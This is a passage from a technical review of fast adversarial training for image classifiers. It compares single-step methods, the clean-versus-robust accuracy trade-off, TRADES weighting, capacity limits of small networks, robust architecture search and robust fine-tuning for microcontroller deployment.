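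None of these comparisons includes a network small enough to fit on a microcontroller. The benchmark used a ResNet-18, and the studies of N-FGSM, adaptive norms and SORA used networks of similar size or larger. A penalty weight tuned for ResNet-18 may be too strong for a network with much less capacity. FGSM-PGI's stored perturbations will also take up a larger share of training memory, because a smaller network needs less memory for activations but the perturbations stay the same size.

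### Choosing by time, memory and risk

The time a fast method saves may not matter for a single training run. On CIFAR-10, averaged PGD took just under two hours and LIET about 43 minutes, and a smaller network would usually train faster with either. A developer who trains one final model can use averaged PGD and avoid most of the risk of collapse. Fast methods are more useful for comparing many small architectures, retraining often or working with larger images.

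If training time is the main constraint, N-FGSM is a sensible starting point. It requires changing only a few lines of code, and no other method in the two tables uses less memory. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FGSM-RS-CS took about as long to train and was more robust, by 0.9 and 1.3 points respectively, but it used about 0.6 GB more memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was slower than N-FGSM and no more robust.

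LIET takes about a third more time but offers the best combination of robustness and memory use on all three datasets in the benchmark. FGSM-PGI is nearly as robust and suits small datasets, where its stored perturbations take little space. NuAT and GAT are hard to recommend for a new dataset unless there is time to tune their penalties.

The acceptable failure rate depends on whether failures are random. If they are, LIET takes less time per successful run than averaged PGD as long as fewer than 63% of its runs fail, and N-FGSM does as long as fewer than 72% fail. Occasional collapses are therefore acceptable if monitoring catches them. If a method fails because it does not suit the data, as N-FGSM did on PathMNIST, repeating the run wastes time. For fine-textured or otherwise unfamiliar images, a short trial of SORA alongside N-FGSM is a sensible precaution. If both lose their robustness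 to PGD, averaged PGD training is safer.

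## Setting the balance between clean accuracy and robustness

Fast methods with similar robust accuracy can differ widely in clean accuracy. In the FastAT Benchmark on CIFAR-10, GAT reached 85.10% clean accuracy and 49.15% under AutoAttack, while LIET reached 80.68% and 49.99%. The difference in clean accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-100, where GAT reached 65.52% clean and 22.06% under AutoAttack, and LIET reached 50.47% and 26.64%. Ordinary training gives about 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so GAT loses about 9 percentage points and LIET about 13. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable, but several training settings control how large it is.

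### A task where the two goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

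With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and each weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

An attacker with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of these features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

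Combining the two kinds of features does not avoid the conflict. Out of 100 inputs, the strong feature is wrong on about five, and a classifier can get these right only by trusting the weak features when the two disagree. But the attacker can create the same disagreement on the other 95. A classifier that trusts the weak features in one such case out of five gets 96% clean accuracy, and loses a fifth of the 95 under attack, which leaves 76%. If it trusts them in four cases out of five, it gets 99% clean accuracy and 19% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do better than this. With a clean error of δ, robust accuracy is at most

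$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta .$$

More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

### Are real image classes far enough apart?

Real images may not be like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between images of different classes by the largest difference in any pixel, which is also how the perturbation budget is measured. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart, or about 54 levels out of 255, while the usual budget lets an attacker change each pixel by at most eight levels.

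This separation between classes is enough for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. Suppose a classifier could compare an input with every possible image of each class and choose the class of the nearest one. An attacked image would be at most eight levels from its own class and at least 46 from any other, so the classifier would still label it correctly. This argument does not apply to the task by Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes there overlap.

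No real classifier has access to every possible image, however, and Yang and colleagues measured distances only within existing datasets. They attribute the gap to training methods, and their measurements support this. A CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD withstood PGD-10 on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images, so its robustness did not fully carry over to new images. On MNIST, adversarial training at ε = 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy.

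Even if a robust classifier exists, it may not be learnable from a realistic amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, and argues that this does not guarantee that a robust one can be learned.

Theorists still disagree about how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, because their assumptions differ. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems with no limit on classifier complexity. They proved that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the most accurate one by at most a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. For finite data, their guarantee requires a number of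 samples that grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{1.5d}$, where d is the number of values in each input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the required number of samples has thousands of digits. By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can lose a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data when the classes are overlapping Gaussians.

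These results are compatible. Clean accuracy and robustness can inherently conflict if a task's classes overlap or the classifier is too simple, but CIFAR-10 shows no sign of such overlap at 8/255. The clean accuracy lost there is probably due to current methods and too little data. That is encouraging for research, but developers who have to use current methods still face the trade-off.

### TRADES and its weight

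The best-known way to control the balance is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across. On CIFAR-10, LIET has a natural error of 19.3% and a boundary error of 30.7%, while GAT has 14.9% and 36.0%.

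TRADES has one loss term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term trains the network to classify the clean image correctly. In the second term, D measures how much the predicted class probabilities change under attack, usually as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training. A very large β pushes the network towards giving the same output for every image, which no attack can change but which makes the network useless as a classifier.

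The attack in TRADES maximises D instead of the usual loss. At the clean image, D and its gradient are both zero, so a single FGSM step from there would have no direction to move in. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by starting from a tiny random change to the image, then taking ten steps. A single-step version would also need a random start.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. Four of them show the pattern:

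| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Robust points gained per clean point lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.5 |

Giving up the first few points of clean accuracy adds a lot of robustness, but giving up the last few adds very little. Zhang and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10, so a developer who cares about clean accuracy should start near the bottom of that range.

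GAT's loss works similarly, and its clean accuracy may be so high because the classification term uses clean images. The penalty weight needs testing on each new dataset, as Pan's experiments with the nuclear-norm penalty showed.

### Other settings that move the balance

Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell as they raised the training ε. Weakening the attack at the same ε can raise it. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports 86.3% clean accuracy and 41.0% under AutoAttack for training with one step from a random start, compared with 82.6% and 48.2% for PGD-10 training. High clean accuracy from a single-step method can therefore simply be the result of a weak training attack.

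The perturbation budget can also differ between images. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, picked out training images that the network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify by an attack of only 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbation on these images raised clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, whereas reducing it on the other images lowered robustness a lot. This fits the smaller gain Zhao and colleagues got by lowering the budget for low-confidence images. However, finding the images takes extra computation, and Wang and colleagues ran this test with PGD training, not a single-step method.

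**Settings unrelated to the attack.** In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) changed one setting at a time while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks. The last row of this table comes from Pan and Yao, who trained the same kind of network on a different schedule.

| Change | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training attacks before they use all their steps | 82.5% → 86.6% | 48.5% → 46.0% |
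| Label smoothing of 0.3 | 82.5% → 82.5% | 48.5% → 49.2% |
| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode during the attack | 82.5% → 83.5% | 48.5% → 48.8% |
| Adam optimiser instead of SGD with momentum | 82.5% → 83.2% | 48.5% → 44.0% |
| Weight averaging | 85.4% → 82.4% | 44.3% → 50.5% |

Stopping attacks early reduced accuracy under PGD-10 by only 0.4 points, but reduced AutoAttack accuracy by 2.5 points. Anyone tuning the balance should therefore check the final candidates with AutoAttack.

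The most attractive option is to compute the attack with batch normalisation in evaluation mode, which uses stored statistics instead of those of the current batch. Across six architectures, this raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. Label smoothing also has little downside, but at 0.4, the value Pan and Yao used for every method, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.3 points.

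Weight averaging shifts the balance towards robustness. On CIFAR-100, for example, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 5.5. It is still usually worth using, since it adds about 1% to training time. The value chosen for weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also matters. According to Pang and colleagues, a slightly different value can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points.

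One way of preventing catastrophic overfitting can be worse than another for both clean accuracy and robustness. With FGSM training, Li, Liu and colleagues prevented it by doubling the stride of the first layer, so that it samples the image more coarsely, and got 83.1% clean accuracy and 44.4% under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function also prevented it but gave 74.9% and 43.0%, so these results give no reason to prefer the smoother function.

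Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, can improve both clean accuracy and robustness. When Yang and colleagues added it to TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 84.7% and accuracy under PGD-10 from 48.6% to 52.3%. With PGD training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

Keeping the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, as Pan and Yao did, favours robustness. Selecting by clean accuracy is risky with single-step training because clean accuracy often rises when robustness collapses. A developer who wants more clean accuracy can set a minimum robust accuracy and choose the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy among those that meet it.

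**Extra or generated data.** If lack of data causes much of the gap, more images should improve both clean and robust accuracy, even if they are unlabelled. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained network labels the extra images and a second network trains robustly on these and the original ones. TRADES suits this approach because its second term needs no labels. Robust self-training did not close the gap when Yang and colleagues ran it without extra images.

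The kind of training data also affects the balance. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model with hard examples, whose useful signal is smaller than ε. In this model, adding more hard examples to the training set raises clean accuracy on hard test inputs but lowers robust accuracy on them. Pan and Yao excluded generated images from their benchmark because very large generated sets can make training and test data less distinct and make a network look more robust than it is. More images also lengthen each epoch, which offsets some of the time a fast method saves.

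### Clean accuracy in the FastAT Benchmark

Choosing a method also sets the balance. These are the clean accuracies for the methods compared earlier by robustness:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 85.10% | 65.52% | 57.33% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 57.62% | 48.07% |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 52.63% | 26.63% |
| LIET | 80.68% | 50.47% | 44.80% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 54.79% | 43.63% |
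| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 56.61% | 47.89% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.22% | 47.50% |

LIET looks less attractive when clean accuracy is considered alongside robustness. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 7.2 points lower than averaged PGD's and 6.1 points lower than FGSM-PGI's. FGSM-PGI was only 0.35 points less robust than LIET, so it is the better choice on CIFAR-100 if its memory use is acceptable.

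### How many inputs must be under attack?

One way to compare GAT and LIET is to ask how often attacks happen. Suppose a share q of inputs is under attack, and the attacker picks them at random. A network with clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R then classifies

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,R$$

of all inputs correctly. LIET overtakes GAT when its advantage on attacked inputs outweighs its disadvantage on the rest, which happens above

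$$q^* = \frac{C_{\text{GAT}}-C_{\text{LIET}}}{(C_{\text{GAT}}-C_{\text{LIET}})+(R_{\text{LIET}}-R_{\text{GAT}})}.$$

On CIFAR-10, this is 4.42/(4.42 + 0.84), or about 84%. On CIFAR-100, it is 15.05/(15.05 + 4.58), or about 77%. The CIFAR-10 figure is sensitive to small errors because the difference in robust accuracy is only 0.84 points. If that difference were 0.3 points larger or smaller, the result would be 79% or 89%. In all of these cases, GAT gets more inputs right unless most of them are under attack.

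The same calculation works for an undefended network. Yang and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, and it reached 93.81% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10. GAT overtakes it when about 15% of inputs are under attack, and LIET when about 21% are. These thresholds are approximate because the undefended network comes from a different study with its own training set-up.

Few devices have 15% of their inputs attacked. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a self-driving car mostly encounters ordinary street signs, so its designer may be tempted to forgo robustness. If 1% of inputs were attacked, the undefended network would get 92.9% of all inputs right and GAT only 84.7%.

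### Why this average misleads

The calculation assumes that attacks fall on random inputs and that all errors are equally harmful. Real attackers choose inputs where an error benefits them. A camera that controls a door may process 10,000 faces a day, only one of which belongs to an intruder. Admitting that intruder would barely change the average, even though the purpose of the defence is to prevent that error.

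Costs can be added to the formula. If an error on an attacked input does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, GAT is better than the undefended network when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{8.71}{49.15\,k}.$$

With k = 1,000, the defence is justified if at least one input in about 5,600 is attacked. The share of attacked inputs, q, also depends on the defence, because attackers target a network more often when it is easy to fool.

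Robust accuracy can overstate the protection. If it is 50%, an attacker with a copy of the model can try several images in advance and use one that works. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that the attack would fail on all ten of ten images would be about one in a thousand. Robust accuracy is more meaningful where the attacker has little choice of input, for example when the target is one particular road sign.

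For these reasons, the break-even share is mainly useful for choosing between two defended networks with similar robust accuracy. Whether to defend a network at all depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and how freely the attacker can choose inputs.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Adversarial training can make a network less robust than ordinary training does. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) showed this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for small training sets and what they call directed attacks, which concentrate their changes on the part of the image that identifies the class, for instance by covering part of an object or changing its lighting.

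Their simplest example has one useful feature, which is +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and 999 noise features with variance 1. The attacker can move the useful feature by up to 4. There are only 50 training examples, so some combination of the noise features will separate them by chance. Adversarial training shrinks the useful feature from 6 to 2 in every training example, so the classifier relies more on the noise. At the middle of the range that their theorem allows, robust error is about 0.4% with ordinary training and about 19% with adversarial training. Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to the attack, but robust error still rises because the classifier makes many more mistakes on clean inputs.

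Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it on 20 images to tell water birds from land birds, using an attack that brightens or darkens the bird. Robust error was 33.5% with adversarial training and 29.1% with ordinary training, even with early stopping for both. The effect reversed at about 200 images. A ResNet-18 trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 behaved similarly when the attack covered a 2-by-2 square of pixels. In these small-data cases, stronger training attacks made the result worse, the opposite of what happens in catastrophic overfitting.

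The result does not carry over directly to the attacks used in the benchmarks, which make small changes across all pixels. For such changes, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on a small set of MNIST digits even improved clean accuracy. But stickers and bad lighting are realistic threats to a camera on a device, and developers often have few images from that camera. They should also train an ordinary network on the same images and compare it with the adversarially trained one under the attack they expect.

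## What a small network loses under adversarial training

The classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist, but that classifier may be too complicated for a network as small as ResNet-8. A small network can also fail when it has enough capacity (the range of functions it can represent) but training doesn't find robust weights. That problem calls for a different training schedule, whereas a network without enough capacity has to be larger.

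### Why a robust boundary needs more capacity

An ordinary classifier has to put each training example on the correct side of its decision boundary, while a robust one must also put every point within ε of the example on that side. Mądry and colleagues argued that this can require a much more complicated boundary, as an example with only three points in a plane can show.

Suppose class A has two points, at (0, 1) and (4, 1), and class B has one, at (2, 0.5). A horizontal line at height 0.75 separates the classes. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.3, each point becomes a square. The squares do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but it cannot be a straight line. The attacker can raise the B point to (2, 0.8) and lower the A points to (0, 0.8) and (4, 0.8), which puts the B point exactly halfway between them. Any line with both A points on one side also has their midpoint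 on that side, so it misclassifies the B point. A robust boundary has to rise over the B square and come down again, and each bend requires at least one more unit in a ReLU network.

### A lower bound on the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke proved a theorem linking size and robustness in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. If the constant is small, small perturbations can change the output only slightly.

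Let a model with p parameters learn from n examples with d input values each, and let σ² be the noise level, the part of the labels' variance that the inputs cannot explain. If the model f fits the training data better than the noise level by some amount γ, then with high probability

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

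where ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n times d. Halving the Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the output depends smoothly on the parameters, and that no parameter is extremely large. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of a random input almost always takes a value close to its average. High-dimensional Gaussians and spheres have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

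The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most inputs, so it outputs at least one of the two labels with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Both labels occur often, so the function matches all n labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with p parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about $nd/L^2$.

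ResNet-8 has about 1.6 parameters per CIFAR-10 training image, and ResNet-18 has about 224. On this account, ResNet-8 has barely enough parameters to fit the images, let alone fit them smoothly.

The theorem implies much less about robust test accuracy. It relates the fit on training data to the model's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from any real image. Bubeck and Sellke call the connection to robust test error an open problem. The bound also doesn't apply if the model doesn't fit the training data below the noise level, for example because training stopped early. The theorem uses squared error and straight-line distance rather than classification error and a cap on the change to each pixel, though Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar law to hold for the cap.

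"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with experiments on MNIST and describes the comparison as highly speculative. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust network needs roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust networks had between 200,000 and three million. The prediction is roughly the right size, but this is a weak test because the assumed dimension spans a factor of ten.

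The factor d also depends on assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and concludes that about n parameters may be enough. For general data, the remaining lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as $n^{1/d}$. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension of 15, $n^{1/d}$ is about 2.1, so the bound rules out very little.

More, Das and colleagues (2026) studied the open problem of test error in *Does Order Matter*, starting from the fact that robust test loss cannot be lower than the label noise level σ². If a model has Lipschitz constant L and clean training loss R, and the attacker can move an input by a distance ρ, its robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{R}+L\rho)^2$. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is at most 0.09 in training and at least 0.25 in testing. A smooth model that fits noisy labels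 closely therefore looks more robust in training than it is. The bounds do not include the parameter count, so they cannot be used to determine how large a robust network must be.

### Small networks that learned nothing

In the classic experiment on capacity, Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network of about 13,000 parameters. It had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters, followed by 64 hidden units. They repeatedly doubled the network's width and trained each version separately with normal training, FGSM and PGD, using ε = 0.3 for both attacks.

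Small networks trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training. By Bubeck and Sellke's reading of the published chart, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters, when the network was four times its original width, and reached about 95% at three million. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a small network has to sacrifice performance on natural images to gain any robustness.

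That conclusion was too strong. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that some small networks fail because training gets stuck. The problem is easiest to see in a linear classifier. If all its weights are zero, it gives every class the same score whatever the input. With ten classes, its loss is then log 10, or about 2.30, and no attack can raise it. Liu and colleagues proved that above a certain ε no other weights have a lower worst-case loss, so training leads to a classifier that ignores its input.

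The proof does not extend to deep networks, but their weights start close to zero, and a large ε makes it harder for the weights to move away from zero. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a larger ε led to smaller gradients early in training and slower progress.

Adversarial training can also make units in a ReLU network die, meaning that they output zero for every training image. It favours dead units because no perturbation changes their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the layers before it receive no gradient and the layers after it produce a constant, so training cannot recover. This is much more likely in narrow layers. If each unit had an independent 50% chance of dying, a layer of four units would have a 1 in 16 chance of dying completely, and a layer of 32 would have a chance of about 1 in four billion.

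Liu and colleagues' remedy was to raise ε gradually. In the linear version of their schedule,

$$\varepsilon(t)=\min\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\ \varepsilon_{\max}\,\frac{t}{T}\Big),$$

where t is the current epoch and T is the length of the warm-up. On MNIST they set ε_max to 0.8 and the target to 0.4, so the budget reached its target halfway through the warm-up and then stayed there. A cosine-shaped version worked about as well.

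They tested this on networks with the same layout as Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks. At two and four times the original width, or about 52,000 and 207,000 parameters, training with a constant ε of 0.4 failed to converge, but both gradual schedules gave competitive results. The narrower network is smaller than the apparent threshold in the earlier experiment, yet it trained successfully with a larger perturbation budget. At least part of that threshold was therefore due to difficulty in optimisation, not a limit on what the network could represent.

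Liu and colleagues also note that pruning large robust networks can produce small robust ones, so direct training misses weights that would make a small network robust. Size still matters once training works, because robust accuracy keeps rising with capacity after ordinary accuracy has levelled off.

Gradual schedules can help larger networks too, and they add no computation. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the linear schedule raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4%, while accuracy under PGD-100 stayed at about 44%. Warming up the learning rate instead was less reliable, and training sometimes failed to converge. These results all come from multi-step training; with a single-step method, the risk of catastrophic overfitting would still rise as ε neared its target.

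This failure looks different from catastrophic overfitting in the training log. A network stuck on one class has about 10% accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set, with or without an attack, and its loss stays near 2.30. In that case, raising ε gradually is worth trying before making the network larger.

### Small networks trained directly on CIFAR-10

How much a small network loses depends heavily on the task. In *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer*, Xu, Li and Yang (2020) used PGD to train a network with four convolutional layers. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it reached 99.5% clean accuracy and 94.6% under PGD-200. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it reached 68.8% clean accuracy and 18.9% under PGD-100.

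Xu and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to learn useful features from CIFAR-10. Overfitting also seems to have contributed. In their training curves, robust test accuracy began to fall after a few epochs of a 400-epoch run, and they describe the network as memorising its adversarial training examples. A network that can memorise has some spare capacity, so stopping earlier might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

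*CAT* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) has the cleanest comparison of sizes. It reports results for several architectures trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With PGD training, MobileNet reached 45.0% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 51.8% for ResNet-18. With TRADES, MobileNet reached 45.3% and ResNet-18 reached 52.6%. The phone-class network's robust accuracy was therefore about seven percentage points lower. PGD-20 probably overstates the robustness of both networks. Under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 fell to 47.6%.

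Results for other phone-class networks are much worse. *Tiny Adversarial Multi-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared hand-designed networks with ones found by search algorithms. RobNet-small comes from an earlier search, and the last two networks in the table come from the paper's own search. All the robust accuracies were measured on CIFAR-10 using only PGD, not AutoAttack.

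| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-100, ε = 8/255 | PGD-100, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | 78.4% | 45.1% | 69.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 4.93 million | 76.1% | 26.7% | 60.3% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 4.82 million | 75.2% | 25.1% | 58.1% |
| RobNet-small | 4.41 million | 78.1% | 48.1% | – |
| Lego-Net | 2.15 million | 80.5% | 34.4% | 70.7% |
| Smallest searched network | 1.68 million | 76.5% | 31.3% | 66.4% |

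MobileNetV3 also scored 26.7% under PGD-20, 18 points below the MobileNet in *CAT*. The two networks are different versions of the design, but differences in training probably account for some of the gap. Even ResNet-18, with the same architecture in both studies, has PGD-20 scores about six points apart. A single published figure for a small network is therefore a poor guide to how well it could do with better training.

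Parameter count is not a reliable guide to robustness either. RobNet-small has 40% of ResNet-18's parameters but is more robust in the table. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues likewise found ResNet-18 slightly more robust than a VGG with more parameters, and about ten points more accurate on clean images when both were trained at a constant ε.

Lego-Net does better than ResNet-18 at ε = 2/255 but is about 11 points worse at 8/255. Xie and colleagues argue that real attacks will usually be closer to the smaller budget. That may be true of some applications, but the attacker chooses the size of the perturbation, and a sticker on a road sign can change pixels by more than 2/255.

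### Does catastrophic overfitting depend on size?

The available comparisons suggest that larger networks collapse more easily. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* found that single-step training collapsed earlier in a WideResNet-28-10 than in a ResNet-18. *ZeroGrad* (2021), which proposes a safeguard for FGSM training, needed a stronger setting for a WideResNet-34-10 than for a ResNet-18. The paper suggests that wide networks are more vulnerable because they have more filters in which a large weight update could trigger a collapse. N-FGSM also needed extra noise for a wide ResNet at a large perturbation budget.

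A small network needs the same PGD checks during training as a large one, because these comparisons don't show that very small networks are safe. They start at ResNet-18, which is far larger than ResNet-8. The larger networks are also both deeper and wider, so the comparisons cannot separate the effect of depth from that of width. The network with a single layer of four filters that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied did collapse. One bad filter matters more when there are only three others, which could offset any advantage of having fewer filters that can go wrong.

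Direct comparisons between fast and multi-step training also help little at this size. Mądry and colleagues trained their small MNIST networks with both FGSM and PGD, but plain FGSM at ε = 0.3 gave no robustness to PGD, so we can infer little from their comparison about later single-step methods. Wong and colleagues found almost no difference between single-step and PGD training on a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, a much easier task. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues and *CAT* used multi-step attacks, while Xie and colleagues used YOPO. None of the three tested whether switching to a single-step method reduces a small network's robustness more than a ResNet-18's. A developer can measure the loss for a particular network by training it once with averaged PGD and once with the fast method, which is practical because small networks train quickly.

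### Searching for a robust architecture

Since networks of similar size differ so much in robustness, the architecture itself is worth optimising. The obstacle is cost, because a search has to compare many candidates and each would normally need its own adversarial training run. Xie and colleagues made this affordable by sharing weights between candidates and by using YOPO, which confines most attack steps to the first layer. Their search has four stages:

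1. Build a supernet, a network with 16 positions that can each hold one of 22 block types at various widths. Every way of filling the positions is a candidate.
2. Train the supernet adversarially. Pick a random candidate, train its share of the weights for 20 epochs with a combination of TRADES and YOPO-5-3, then pick another.
3. Run an evolutionary search over the candidates for 20 generations. Each candidate borrows its weights from the supernet, so measuring its clean and robust accuracy takes no training. The search keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on clean accuracy, robust accuracy and parameter count together.
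4. Train the surviving architectures from scratch.

One epoch of supernet training took 2.5 minutes on a single V100 GPU, so the full 1,000 epochs took about 42 hours. Based on the number of passes, PGD-10 would have taken about 92 hours. The last stage matters because architectures trained from scratch did better than those that kept and fine-tuned the supernet's weights, so the supernet is useful only for choosing an architecture.

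A weak attack can be good enough for choosing a network. When Xie and colleagues trained the supernet with ten attack steps, the best resulting network reached 73.2% clean accuracy and 31.0% under PGD-10. With two steps, it reached 76.5% and 31.8%, and with one step, 73.2% and 29.4%. Small differences between single searches may be chance, but using two steps instead of ten did no visible harm. Fast methods suit the search well because it only has to rank candidates, and the best ones are trained again afterwards.

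The best architectures used wide layers and attention blocks near the input, and narrower blocks that need less computation further on. Attention blocks let distant parts of the image influence each other. Xie and colleagues built Lego-Net by choosing the most common block and width at each position. It had slightly fewer parameters than their best searched network, but raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 31.7% to 35.0% and clean accuracy from 79.9% to 80.5%. The same approach improved both figures on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

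Unlike Mądry and colleagues, Xie and colleagues conclude that robustness may not depend closely on model size. They base this on a comparison of networks with 1.68 and 1.75 million parameters, a 4% difference that is far too small to test the claim.

Better training may improve Lego-Net's robust accuracy at 8/255. Xie and colleagues trained the final networks with a weight decay of 0.005, ten times the value they used for the supernet, and Pang and colleagues found that robust accuracy is very sensitive to weight decay.

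The search also optimised the number of parameters, which is the wrong measure of size for a microcontroller. At one byte per parameter, Lego-Net needs about 2.15 MB, slightly more than the storage on the NUCLEO board. Even a version that fitted could run out of working memory, because activations are largest near the input, where the search tends to put wide layers. A search for such a device would need to optimise peak activation memory as well as the number of parameters.

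## Starting from a larger or already robust network

Starting from a robust network can help because pruning a large one, which means deleting most of its weights, can produce a small robust network that direct training would not. A developer can also train a small network to imitate a large robust one, or fine-tune an existing robust model. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so the robust model must already be small enough to fit on the device.

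### Fine-tuning a robust model with FGSM

The procedure is to take a model already adversarially trained on a large dataset, replace its last layer with one for the new classes, and continue adversarial training on the new images with a single-step attack.

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* examined whether such runs collapse. It fine-tuned two image transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, for 20 or 40 epochs on five datasets: Caltech256 (everyday objects), Stanford Dogs, Oxford Flowers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each transformer has more than 80 million parameters and had already been robustly trained on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Some runs updated all the weights, while others updated just the last layer, or the last layer plus either the bias terms or small added layers called adapters. Each combination ran with PGD-7 and with plain FGSM, which has no random start.

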